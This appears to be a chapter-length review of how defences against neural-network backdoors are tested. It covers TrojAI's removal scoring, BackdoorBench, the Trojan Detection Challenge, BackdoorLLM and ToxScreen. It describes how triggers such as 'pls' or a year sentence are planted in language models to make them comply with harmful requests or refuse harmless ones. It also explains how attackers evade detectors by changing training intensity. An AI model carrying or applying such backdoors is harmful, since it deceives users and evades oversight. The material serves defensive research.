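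The difference comes from the clean models. They have no ASR to reduce, so the evaluators set the first factor to 1, and a clean model's Fidelity is the share of its MMLU score that it keeps. The MMLU averages on the leaderboard are consistent with a test set of 12 backdoored models and 9 clean ones. With that mix, software that returned every model unchanged would score 0 on the backdoored models and 1 on the clean ones, for an average of 0.43. The example code scored slightly higher than that, and three of the seven entries scored lower.

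If MMLU started near 0.59, where the example code left it, working backwards gives average scores on the backdoored models of about 0.18 for the first-place entry and about 0.24 for the second-place entry. The second-place entry was better at removing backdoors, but it ranked lower because it lowered the clean models' MMLU scores by about 14%.

The entry with the lowest remaining ASR achieved it by ruining the models, whose MMLU score of 0.25 was no better than guessing on four-option questions. The entry still scored 0.30.

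With 21 models, fully repairing one more backdoored model raises the average by about 0.05. The winner's lead over the example code is therefore smaller than the gain from two extra repairs, and the order of the top entries is weak evidence of which method is better. NIST published the test models in August 2025, so a new score on them would no longer come from a sequestered test.

### Rejecting and cleaning inputs

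Reese and colleagues sort removal methods into three families: rejecting suspicious inputs, cleaning inputs before the model sees them, and correcting the model itself.

Peraton's DUBIOUS and DBMAP belong to the first family. They alter clean samples in many ways and record how the model's outputs change, which gives a range of normal changes. They then alter each new input in the same ways and reject it if the changes in output fall outside that range. The method works on any kind of model or data, but it is more accurate if the defender can guess the type of trigger, such as a photo filter.

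For the second family, a team at Boston University blurred the images in TrojAI's image round, because triggers tend to consist of fine detail, which blurring removes. The team also tried removing the fine detail with a Fourier transform. A trigger that applies a colour filter to the whole picture has little fine detail, so it would presumably survive either treatment.

SRI developed a method called PSMA, in which a separate network compares the model's internal activations on a new input with its activations on 300 clean reference images. One version rejects inputs that appear to contain a trigger, while the other replaces the activations with corrected ones so that the model still gives an answer.

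Both versions, rejection and activation correction, did far better in the June 2024 image round than any entry did on the language models. Pruning weights, the simple method SRI used for comparison, had a Fidelity of 0.52 and left the triggers working 24% of the time. Rejection had a Fidelity of 0.79 and left them working 20% of the time. Activation correction left them working 7% of the time, and its Fidelity was 0.97 according to the chapter's results table but 0.94 according to the chapter's text.

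However, PSMA had a lot of help. SRI trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, with up to 20 triggered images from each backdoored model. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* catalogue entry, the training set for the removal round also has 288 image classifiers, compared with two models in the language round. Reese and colleagues themselves question how realistic relying on poisoned examples is, since attackers don't normally disclose their triggers.

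In a separate SRI test of activation correction, triggers worked 18% of the time when the reference images came from the model's own domain and 29% when they came from a different one. A buyer with few images from the model's domain is therefore likely to get a worse result than the leaderboard score.

Filters and activation correction also leave the backdoor in the weights. If somebody later copies the model without the extra software, the trigger will work again.

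### Correcting the model

Training a model further on clean data is the obvious way to correct it but often fails to remove a backdoor, even when neurons that look suspicious are pruned first. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Selective Amnesia* that a well-trained backdoored model already gets nearly all the clean examples right, so further training on them hardly changes the weights and the backdoor remains.

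SEAM is one of two methods that Reese and colleagues single out as promising. It makes the model forget both its normal task and any backdoor, then teaches it the normal task again. First, the defender gives a small set of clean examples random wrong labels and trains the model on them until its accuracy collapses, to below 20% for a task with ten classes. Then the defender trains the model on clean examples with the correct labels. This restores the normal task but mostly not the backdoor, because none of the examples contain the trigger. The defender doesn't need to have the trigger or know whether the model has a backdoor.

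In one test on small photographs in ten classes, SEAM cut the ASR of a backdoored network from 100% to 2.1%, while accuracy fell only from 93.1% to 92.1%. The researchers used 0.1% of the training data for forgetting and 10% for recovery. On models from five TrojAI detection rounds, they used 0.1% for both steps, or three to five pictures per class for the image classifiers. SEAM took less than a minute per model.

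Zhu and colleagues report an average "Fidelity" of 88% to 93% on those rounds, compared with 53% to 73% for two older methods. But their formula is different:

(accuracy after − ASR after) / accuracy before

Both repaired models in the invented example score 0.71 on TrojAI's formula. On the formula SEAM uses, the model that still responds to its trigger scores (0.57 − 0.24)/0.60 = 0.55, while the one with no working trigger still scores 0.71. SEAM's published figures therefore can't be compared with the scores on TrojAI's leaderboard.

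Some of the text models SEAM was tested on were also easier to repair than a modern chatbot would be. In two of the rounds, the testers kept a pre-trained language model fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it, so the backdoor could only be in the classifier. SEAM's Peraton and Indiana University team entered the language-model removal round and scored 0.42, slightly less than it would have scored by changing nothing. The leaderboard lists teams, not methods, so the team may have used a method other than SEAM.

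The other promising method, ETF-FT, comes from the University of California San Diego. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern that appears when a large classifier trains for a long time. The model's internal representations of each class cluster together, and the classes spread out as evenly as possible. With three classes, for example, their directions are 120 degrees apart. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or ETF.

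*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) presents experiments in which backdoors weakened this symmetry. The proposed repair replaces the model's last layer with a randomly generated ETF, freezes it, and trains the other layers on a little clean data. This training changes the model's representations to fit the new layer, and the clean data contain no examples that would restore the backdoor.

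In a test with photo filters as triggers and clean data equal to 5% of the training set, accuracy after the repair was about 85%. The remaining ASR averaged 2.3% for one filter and 14.9% for the other. The second average had a spread of 20.7 points, so the repair must have worked much better in some cases than in others. The researchers leave to future work a theoretical explanation and the question of how much the choice of random ETF matters.

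Reese and colleagues write that SEAM and ETF-FT both seemed to do well on Fidelity, but their chapter on removal has no TrojAI Fidelity score for either.

SRI's Tele-LoRA is a correction method made for large language models. It runs harmless sentences through the model and uses the activations to predict a small set of weight changes that should suppress the backdoor. This does not need the memory that training the large model would take, but training the predictor requires language models with known backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe its results on resistance to jailbreaks but none on backdoors.

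### Certified removal

Most removal methods are rules of thumb, and an attacker who knows the rule can design a backdoor to get around it. Reese and colleagues therefore argue for certified removal, with a mathematical guarantee. Their example is randomised smoothing, which adds noise during training so that small changes to an input matter less. Smoothing usually guarantees that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer, so it would not cover a larger trigger. A buyer of a finished model would also depend on the supplier to have trained it this way.

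The chapter has no test result for certified removal and no guarantee for any TrojAI model. It only makes the case for more research.

### Unknown triggers and later training

Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still an unsolved scientific problem.

Even a high Fidelity score would not show that a model is clean, because NIST measured ASR only with triggers it had planted itself. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024), the data record for the language-model test set, describes the poisoned models as having "a known trigger". A buyer without the trigger can't calculate Fidelity. If a supplier had planted two backdoors and the repair disabled only one, a test using only the disabled backdoor's trigger would still give the repair a perfect score.

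The rounds also ended without anyone training the returned models further and measuring ASR again, so Fidelity doesn't show whether a removed backdoor stays removed. A backdoor removed with SEAM, for example, might return. When Zhu and colleagues compared a network before and after SEAM's forgetting step, the layers near the output had changed most, while the early layers had kept many of their features. If those include the features that respond to the trigger, later training might reconnect them to the attacker's chosen output.

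## BackdoorBench and the re-testing of published defences

SEAM's published scores aren't comparable with TrojAI's because the two use different formulas. Much academic research on backdoors has the same problem. Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the models, attacks and measurements themselves and compare their method with a few older ones. "Defence" here covers methods for detecting backdoors, methods for removing them, and training methods that try to stop them from forming.

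BackdoorBench is an academic attempt to test backdoor attacks on image classifiers, and defences against them, under the same conditions. A team based mainly at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, first presented it in 2022. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an extended version with 20 attacks and 32 defences, up from 8 and 9.

### Modules, metrics and grid

The software keeps attacks and defences separate so researchers can pair them freely. To simulate an attacker who can only alter data, the attack module adds the trigger to a chosen share of a clean dataset, changes the labels if the attack requires it, and outputs the poisoned dataset. To simulate an attacker who controls the whole training process, such as an outside supplier, it outputs a backdoored model and its trigger.

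The defence module in BackdoorBench accepts either a poisoned dataset or a backdoored model. Defences that start from the dataset can look for the poisoned images or train a model in a way that keeps the backdoor from forming. Those that start from the model also use a few clean images, and can test whether the model has a backdoor, find the neurons responsible or try to remove the backdoor.

Besides ASR and clean accuracy, BackdoorBench measures robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. If a repaired network stops classifying a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign, but now classifies it as a warning sign, ASR falls and robust accuracy doesn't rise.

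A combined score, the defence effectiveness rate or DER, takes account of both the backdoor and the normal task:

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

A similar score, the robust improvement rate, uses the rise in robust accuracy in place of the fall in ASR. A defence that changes nothing gets 0.5 on either score.

DER subtracts percentage points, whereas TrojAI's Fidelity multiplies proportions, so the two can rank the same repairs differently. The two hypothetical repairs from the removal tests both had a Fidelity of 0.71. The one that left the trigger working 24% of the time has a DER of about 0.85, and the one that disabled the trigger but damaged the model has a DER of about 0.90.

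DER also penalises ruining a model less if the model's accuracy was low to begin with. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, one of BackdoorBench's networks classifies only 58% of images correctly even without poisoning. If a backdoored version had the same accuracy and an ASR of 100%, a defence that reduced it to random guessing would still score about 0.71.

For the main comparison, Wu and colleagues used 12 attacks, 16 defences, 5 poisoning ratios from 0.1% to 10%, 4 network designs and 4 datasets. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet. Testing every combination would give 15,360 pairs of attack and defence, but the published total is 11,492. Part of the gap may be because three of the defences need a type of layer that some network designs lack.

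### What the grid showed

Heavier poisoning does not always help the attacker. Networks tend to learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, so one defence, ABL, sets aside the images learned fastest and later trains the network to unlearn them. In a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, all 500 images that ABL set aside were poisoned. With 5% poisoned, none of the 500 were, so ABL had nothing useful to unlearn. Testing only one of these ratios could have made ABL look either reliable or useless.

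Fine-tuning on clean images also worked better against heavy poisoning. According to Wu and colleagues, at 5% poisoning the network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so further training changed it little. At 10% it classified only 92% correctly, so training changed it more. Zhu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the failures of fine-tuning.

Most defences scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets. Most also removed the simple BadNets patch easily but were less effective against Blended, another 2017 attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. In an earlier version of the paper, Wu and colleagues also found that activation clustering and another early method for finding poisoned data were ineffective on all four datasets. They left language models to future work.

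### Open and hidden test models

BackdoorBench publishes its poisoned data, its backdoored models and the same models after each defence has been applied. Anyone can use these to reproduce a score or investigate why a defence failed, as with ABL's 500 images. But a researcher can adjust a new defence until it beats the published triggers, or report only the combinations in which it wins. A high score on an open benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well a defence would work on an unfamiliar model.

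TrojAI's sequestered tests made that kind of tuning harder, although a detector could still learn the testers' habits from the labelled training models. Because the test models were hidden, outsiders also couldn't check whether a round was too easy. Testers can get most of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by publishing the models after scoring, but they then need new models for the next round.

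### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The attacks in BackdoorBench don't change in response to the defences. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the NeurIPS 2022 machine-learning conference, set entrants who built backdoors meant to escape detectors against entrants who built detectors. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) report in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* that 193 teams joined and 70 submitted entries.

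The main detection track used 3,000 image classifiers, half of them backdoored, and the organisers kept secret which test models were backdoored. They designed the backdoors to be harder to detect than standard ones. The best of three well-known detectors, Neural Cleanse, had an ROC-AUC of 0.74, but the winning entry reached 0.9998.

In other tracks, entrants analysed models that they knew had backdoors. The winner identified the class the attacker had chosen in 98.6% of cases. Locating the trigger on the image was much harder. The score was the area shared by the predicted and true patches, divided by the area that either one covered, and the best entry averaged only 28%. A buyer who wanted to show a supplier the trigger would therefore have had much weaker evidence than the detection scores suggest.

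In the evasion track, each entry was a set of 200 backdoored classifiers of handwritten digits, and every backdoor needed an ASR above 97%. The organisers ran three detectors on each set and used the highest ROC-AUC as the entry's score, so a lower score was better for the entrant. Standard backdoors scored 0.94, and the top three entries scored between 0.49 and 0.54, which is about chance. One of the detectors did no better than chance even though the organisers had trained it on the submitted models.

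The scoring rule was flawed because it rewarded entrants for pushing two of the detectors below an ROC-AUC of 0.5. A detector with an ROC-AUC of 0.3 is as useful as one with 0.7, because its scores can be reversed. Mazeika and colleagues report that, after allowing for this, the winners' backdoors were still harder to detect than the organisers' own evasive backdoors.

For the final round, the organisers used one of the top evasion methods to build 1,000 new digit classifiers, half with backdoors. The well-known detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60, while two teams with new detectors scored 1.00. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a backdoor that escapes existing detectors may still be easy for a new detector to find.

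That is encouraging, but the detectors had an advantage because the evasion method was fixed before the final round began. One of the perfect detectors was also a classifier trained on the networks' weights, which requires examples of the attack. In a real purchase, the supplier can study published detectors before planting a backdoor, and the buyer has no examples. The evasion track is closer to that situation, so a clean result from well-known detectors is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor if the supplier could have tested it on them first.

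### Sixteen defences, tested again

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences (15 in some passages of the paper), five attacks, four network designs and three datasets. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes).

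The table gives average results for five of the defences with 5% of the training data poisoned. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean data and trains the original to imitate it. Metasift searches the training data for a clean subset. PDB plants its own backdoor to counter the attacker's. TR is designed to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that can be replaced, and BadExpert filters inputs.

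| Defence | ASR, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ASR, ImageNet-1K | Clean accuracy, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 20.5% | 61.8% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Metasift | 47.5% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 71.1% |
| PDB | 22.0% | 62.2% | No result | No result |
| TR | 17.9% | 53.3% | 11.0% | 14.4% |
| BadExpert | 87.9% | 82.2% | 69.0% | 76.9% |

NAD is one of the best defences on CIFAR-100, where Metasift ruins the models, but on ImageNet-1K Metasift is the only defence that works well and NAD reduces accuracy to the level of guessing. NAD's 50% ASR on ImageNet-1K probably doesn't come from a surviving backdoor, because it is also 50% when nobody has poisoned the data. A broken network that gives every picture the same label has an ASR of 100% if that label is the attacker's and 0% if it isn't, so an average over several such networks is little evidence of a backdoor.

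The comparison isn't perfectly even, because two of the five attacks hardly worked on ImageNet-1K. But this can't explain the swap, which also happened without any attack. On unpoisoned data, accuracy after NAD was 68.3% on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet-1K, while accuracy after Metasift was 12.6% and 70.9%.

The results also depended on the network design. On CIFAR-100, TR reduced ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% on ViT-B/16, a transformer. The ranking of defences also changed with the type of trigger. NAD and PDB reduced ASR to 1% or less for some triggers on CIFAR-100 but did not stop Narcissus, a clean-label attack. The defences with the lowest ASR against Narcissus left the models with single-digit accuracy.

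A defence that copes with hard attacks may also fail on easy ones. Incompatibility clustering, published in 2023, left the original BadNets patch working 93.8% of the time. Repeating the same experiment can also give different results. When Abad and colleagues ran one BadNets test ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences.

### Default settings

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code. They consider this the only fair and realistic choice, but admit that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. Their experiments show that default settings often don't work well on a new dataset, but they don't show how the defences would rank after careful tuning.

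BackdoorBench reports that several defences reached their best results only with particular settings, and that the pruning methods were especially sensitive to tuning. With NAD, a strong emphasis on imitating the fine-tuned copy severely reduced clean accuracy, while a weak emphasis left the Blended backdoor working.

A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure ASR, and so can't use it to tune a defence. But any buyer would notice an accuracy of 0.1% and try other settings, so NAD may do better in practice than it did on ImageNet-1K. It is not known how much of the backdoor NAD would remove at a usable accuracy.

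Abad and colleagues also calculated how much each defence's ASR differs, on average, from its mean across datasets. With ASRs of 10%, 20% and 60%, for example, the mean is 30%, the deviations are 20, 10 and 30 points, and the score is 20. A lower score is meant to be better, and TR, PDB and I-BAU scored close to zero. However, PDB had no result on ImageNet-1K, and I-BAU left the models there with an accuracy of about 2%, which is too low for its steady ASR to count in its favour.

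### What the papers leave out

On ImageNet-1K at 5% poisoning, I-BAU had an ASR of 4.4% and a clean accuracy of 1.7%. A paper that reported only the ASR could present this as a success, and the survey suggests many papers would omit clean accuracy. About 65% of the papers from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences report ASR, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, report clean accuracy.

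Most papers also don't discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor. This is a serious omission for buyers, since most of their models are presumably clean. About 5% of papers report running time. In the new experiments, three defences, including PDB, sometimes failed to finish within ten hours, and some runs on ImageNet-1K failed because they needed more than 300 GB of memory.

The choice of tests is narrow. According to Abad and colleagues, 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are small, easy datasets, and only about 20% of papers used ImageNet-1K. In their conclusion, they make the stronger claim that the 73% used *only* the easy datasets. Only 9 of the 183 papers measured how well the attack's trigger was hidden. About 80% of the papers came with source code, without which the re-testing would hardly have been possible.

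### The pitfalls of 2020

Some of these complaints are old. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, tested leading defences on nine backdoored networks and found that none worked on all of them. Even if an ASR below 20% counts as success, fine-pruning succeeded on only one network. Neural Cleanse succeeded on three, but for two of those the researchers had to supply the attacker's target class.

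Veldanda and Garg listed three pitfalls. Many researchers had tested their defence only on backdoors trained with a single set of hyperparameters, such as one learning rate. Fine-pruning had originally worked against a backdoor triggered by sunglasses, but when Veldanda and Garg trained it with different settings, its attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 96% after fine-pruning. The defences also made narrow assumptions about the attack, for example that the trigger was small or that every triggered image was assigned to the same class. Finally, researchers had often not tried an adaptive attack, which is designed by someone who knows how the defence works.

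The narrow assumptions remain. The five attacks that papers test most often all date from 2021 or earlier, and most use visible triggers and wrong labels. Defences also still depend on the attacker's settings, as ABL's results at different poisoning ratios show. Abad and colleagues varied the poisoning ratio but not the attacker's learning rate, so their experiments can't show whether newer defences handle changes in the learning rate better.

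Adaptive attacks are now fairly common, considered in 58% of the papers overall, 67% of those at security conferences and 55% of those at AI conferences. This doesn't fit the claim in Abad and colleagues' introduction that such tests almost never happen. The count doesn't measure how hard researchers tried to break their own defence. Veldanda and Garg looked at too few defences to give a comparable percentage for 2020, so the size of any improvement is uncertain.

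### Recommendations for an official test

Abad and colleagues make eleven recommendations. They wrote them for researchers, but an official tester could adopt most of them.

| Recommendation | Use in an official test |
|---|---|
| Publish source code | Partly: a tester can demand working software, but a vendor may refuse to publish it |
| Study defences for every stage of training | No, this is a research priority |
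| Vary datasets, network designs, attacks and rival defences | Yes |
| Combine general and specialised defences | No, this is advice on design |
| Include triggers hidden in different ways | Yes |
| Report running time on the same hardware | Yes |
| Report the effect on models without a backdoor | Yes, as in TrojAI's removal rounds |
| Test simple, worst-case and adaptive attacks | Simple attacks easily, adaptive ones with difficulty |
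| Tune and validate on several datasets | Yes, by requiring the same settings throughout |
| Repeat runs and report the spread | Yes, at extra cost |
| Agree on a standard protocol | Yes |

Reporting a defence's effect on clean models is probably the most useful check for the effort it takes. It needs no trigger, a buyer can repeat it, and it would have revealed the problems with both NAD on ImageNet-1K and Metasift on CIFAR-100. The tester should publish that figure separately, because TrojAI averaged it into Fidelity, which let software that did nothing score 0.43.

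Adaptive attacks are harder to include, since a tester would have to design a new attack for each defence. An easier way, suggested by the Trojan Detection Challenge, is to let outside teams attack the defences. An official version would need to reverse the order of the challenge's final round, so that attackers have access to the finished detectors before they build their backdoors.

The computation required limits how much testers can do. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time, excluding two of the detectors and all failed runs. Abad and colleagues recommend variety over numbers, so a tester could choose a few very different combinations and use the time saved to repeat each one.

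Neither the eleven recommendations nor BackdoorBench's five metrics cover persistence. Testing for it would mean training a defended model further and measuring ASR again, because later training can reactivate a backdoor in a repaired model.

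## BackdoorLLM and later detection tests for language models

BackdoorBench covers only image classifiers, and many methods for image models don't work on chatbots. Neural Cleanse, for example, has to try every class in turn as the attacker's possible target. A road-sign classifier has a short list of classes, but a chatbot can write anything, so there is no such list. The target might be a fixed sentence, a hostile tone or a security flaw that differs in every piece of code.

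Searching for the trigger is hard too. DBS can search through text by mixing words mathematically, but it still needs a target. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) also gives about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers.

Ordinary words also change a model's answers for good reasons. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a sentiment classifier that labelled text as positive when it contained the trigger "Tell me seriously". When the researchers ranked phrases by how confidently the model chose "positive" after each was added, the real trigger came 1,892nd. Words such as "beautifully" and "proficient" scored high, as one would expect even in a model without a backdoor.

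A trigger can also be a topic, a style of writing or a belief about the date, rather than a phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers of this kind, such as the year being 2028, when they already knew what the backdoor made the model do. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### What BackdoorLLM contains

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, present a benchmark for backdoors in models that generate text. The NeurIPS conference published *BackdoorLLM* in 2025 in its track for datasets and benchmarks. It has eight attacks in four families:

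| Family | Attacks | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | BadNets, VPI, Sleeper, MTBA, CTBA | The fine-tuning examples |
| Weight poisoning | BadEdit | Selected weights, directly |
| Hidden-state attack | TA² | The model's internal activations |
| Chain-of-thought attack | BadChain | The worked examples in the prompt |

The five data-poisoning attacks differ mainly in their triggers. BadNets, a text version of the yellow-square attack, uses a single word. VPI uses a topic, and Sleeper uses a short marker such as a year. MTBA uses several trigger words, and CTBA spreads the parts of one trigger through the prompt.

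BadChain changes the prompt rather than the model, so it is not a backdoor in the same sense as the other attacks. The attacker adds a false reasoning step to the worked examples that come before the user's question, and the model copies that step. A buyer could not detect the attack by scanning the model's weights.

The benchmark covers seven attacker goals. Two concern sentiment: misclassifying a text, and writing about a topic in a hostile or favourable tone. The others are refusing harmless requests, complying with harmful ones (jailbreaking), producing toxic text, producing biased text, and giving wrong answers to maths problems. Li and colleagues list six models, all from 2024 or earlier: GPT-2, three sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B.

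### Scoring generated text

The rule for deciding whether a response shows the backdoor behaviour can greatly change the score. For the BadChain attack, Li and colleagues calculate one success rate from responses that contain the attacker's reasoning step and another from responses that end in the exact answer the attacker wanted. On a set of school maths problems, the attack's success rate against the smallest Llama 2 model was 82.5% by the first rule and 8.6% by the second.

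BackdoorLLM also measures the attack success rate (ASR) both with and without the trigger, and having both rates is essential for jailbreaks. After the BadNets attack, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied with 91% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 9% when it wasn't. Mistral 7B complied with 90% with the trigger and 58% without it, but it had complied with about 84% before the attack. The triggered rates alone would make the two backdoors look equally strong, even though Mistral with the trigger was hardly more compliant than the original model.

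### What the attacks achieved

Data poisoning almost always worked on sentiment classification, where triggered ASR was between 87.5% and 100%. Changing the tone of free text was harder. BadNets succeeded 65% to 92% of the time, depending on the model, but Sleeper succeeded only 5% to 13% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that a numeric trigger such as "2024" is not distinctive enough for a large model to associate with a behaviour. However, Sleeper made the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 refuse requests 93% of the time, so the trigger alone can't explain the failures.

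BadEdit, which needs only 15 examples, worked almost perfectly on GPT-2. It worked less well on Llama 3, which chose the attacker's sentiment label 61% to 71% of the time with the trigger and 48% of the time without it. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the many redundant weights in larger models, which make it harder to find the right ones to edit.

With BadChain, model size had the opposite effect. On the school maths problems, the share of responses with the attacker's exact answer rose from 8.6% on the smallest Llama 2 to 84.4% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Models that are good at following reasoning steps also follow the attacker's false step. A tester therefore can't treat results on a small model as either the best or the worst case for a large one.

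### How little of it tests defences

The main results include 158 measurements of undefended attacks and 60 of attacks after a defence was applied. All 60 come from one model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and cover five data-poisoning attacks and two attacker goals. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) with the trigger present.

| Defence | Refusing harmless requests | Jailbreaking |
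|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Quantisation (storing weights less precisely) | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changed decoding settings | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |

In Li and colleagues' attack experiments, the jailbreaking trigger worked 84.2% of the time on average without a defence. Compared with that rate, only CleanGen made a real difference, and it still left the trigger working 42% of the time. The paper's defence table gives the undefended rate as 96.1%, which would mean that every method helped at least a little, but its undefended figures for jailbreaking are identical to those for sentiment misclassification elsewhere in the paper, apparently by mistake.

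The two columns probably differ because of how the model already behaved without a backdoor. This Llama 2 then complied with 21% to 26% of the harmful requests but almost never refused a harmless one. Li and colleagues suggest that further training may weaken a model's safety training, so a defence could make a jailbreak easier while removing the backdoor.

BackdoorLLM comes closest to measuring persistence in its fine-tuning row. Fine-tuning reduced the refusal ASR from 99% to 11% for VPI, the topic trigger, but only from 94.5% to 70% for BadNets. Both backdoors worked well on delivery, but only BadNets would have given a customer much trouble after fine-tuning.

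The seventh defence uses another language model to judge whether a prompt contains a trigger, but it was poor at detecting backdoor prompts in the refusal task. None of the seven determines whether the model itself has a backdoor, so the benchmark provides no ROC-AUC or false positive rate that a buyer could use to choose a model scanner. BackdoorLLM mostly tests attacks, with a small test of removal and very little on detection.

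### Training a backdoor to escape detection

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tests whether detectors that do well on a benchmark still work when the attacker trains the model a little differently. The study appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2025. Its models are text classifiers, so the detectors have a fixed list of classes to go through.

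They tested three detectors:

- PICCOLO searches for a trigger word by word, then analyses how strongly the words it finds separate one class from another.
- DBS searches with the weighted mixtures of vocabulary entries used in TrojAI.
- The Meta Classifier uses weight analysis, with a random forest that learned from the weight statistics of 80 example models. Yan and colleagues used another 20 models for tuning.

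First, Yan and colleagues ran the detectors on 140 sentiment models from TrojAI's ninth round to confirm that they worked.

| Detector | Clean models classified correctly | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta Classifier | 100% | 69% |

Then they planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019. They used two datasets, one for film-review sentiment and one for hate speech, and three triggers: a rare word, a natural sentence and an unusual sentence structure. For each combination, they varied how intensively they trained the model on the poisoned examples.

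| Training | Share of data poisoned | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (default) | 3% | 0.00001 | When ASR reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When ASR reached 70% |

Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoor harder to detect than default training did in 12 of 18 comparisons, which covered two datasets, three triggers and three detectors. In the most extreme case, on the hate-speech data, the share of backdoored models that the Meta Classifier detected fell from 100% to 0%.

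In the six comparisons without a decline, the detectors did not always perform well. PICCOLO caught almost none of the moderately trained models on the film-review data, so its detection rate could hardly fall.

DBS and the Meta Classifier had the most trouble with backdoors hidden by aggressive training. DBS uses trigger inversion, which follows gradients to search for the trigger. Aggressive training makes the model respond to the exact trigger and not to similar text, so the gradients give little guidance until the search is very close to the trigger. It also moves the weights much further from those of a clean model, so the Meta Classifier has to classify models unlike any it was trained on.

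Conservative training was better at evading PICCOLO. The slope that guides the search is still there, but the error score that the detector tries to minimise is higher at the real trigger. For the sentence trigger, this score was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a detector could find the trigger and still dismiss it.

An attacker wouldn't need any special technique for this. In the TrojAI round that Yan and colleagues describe, the testers used learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00004 and poisoned 1% to 10% of the data. The aggressive learning rate is only slightly above that range and the conservative settings are slightly below it, although 200 passes is a lot of training. Veldanda and Garg showed the same weakness in defences for image models in 2020.

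The study used one small model, and its detection rates for the new models cover only backdoored ones, so we can't tell whether false positives also changed. Still, a buyer can't control a supplier's learning rate, so a detection rate measured only at default settings is little evidence that a detector would catch a supplier who is trying to avoid detection. Yan and colleagues suggest including models trained at different intensities in a detector's training data, but they did not test this.

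### What the defender has to know

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, examines chatbots rather than classifiers. It reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but that none reliably reveals the backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be a fuller version of the same benchmark, with about 800 backdoored models.

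All the tests give the defender the same level of access. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as compliance with harmful requests, but does not have the training data, a clean version of the model or any information about the trigger. Nor does the defender know whether the model has a backdoor. Earlier studies often gave the defender one or more of these advantages, which Hughes and colleagues consider unrealistic.

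In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a blog post about the work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that the defender needs to be told which behaviour to look for. If someone types "Respond Spanish:" before a question, a normal model answers in Spanish. This fixed phrase changes the model's behaviour much as a trigger does, but nobody minds. Searching for every such phrase would produce huge numbers of false positives, so the defender has to decide in advance what counts as harmful.

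The benchmark has four attacker goals: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, writing in a negative tone, and writing negatively about one person. The triggers range from easy to very hard to search for:

- the single token "pls"
- a sentence giving the year as 2027
- phrases related to Joe Biden, with his plain name held back from training and used only in testing
- a prompt written in Gen Z slang
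- any discussion of Elon Musk, with no special wording at all

Hughes and colleagues planted these backdoors in six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and trained a matching clean model for each configuration. They varied the share of poisoned data from 1% to 10%, but used 10% for most models.

Not every backdoor worked reliably. For the negative-tone attack, the best ASR was 85% on a 4-billion-parameter model but only 8% on the 70-billion-parameter one. Matching the word "safe" was enough to score the labelling attack, but the other attacks needed a second language model to judge whether the response was harmful or negative.

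### Finding the trigger or finding a jailbreak

The simplest method in ToxScreen is to try a long list of candidate triggers. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger, and attached each candidate to about 150 prompts, producing 3.6 million responses per model. They ranked the candidates by attack success rate (ASR). The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

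That result is optimistic for a buyer, because the trigger was on the list and the researchers put each candidate where the trigger had been during training. A buyer who tried every token in the vocabulary would include "pls", but not a whole sentence about the year. No list of tokens can include a trigger that is any discussion of a particular person, however it is worded.

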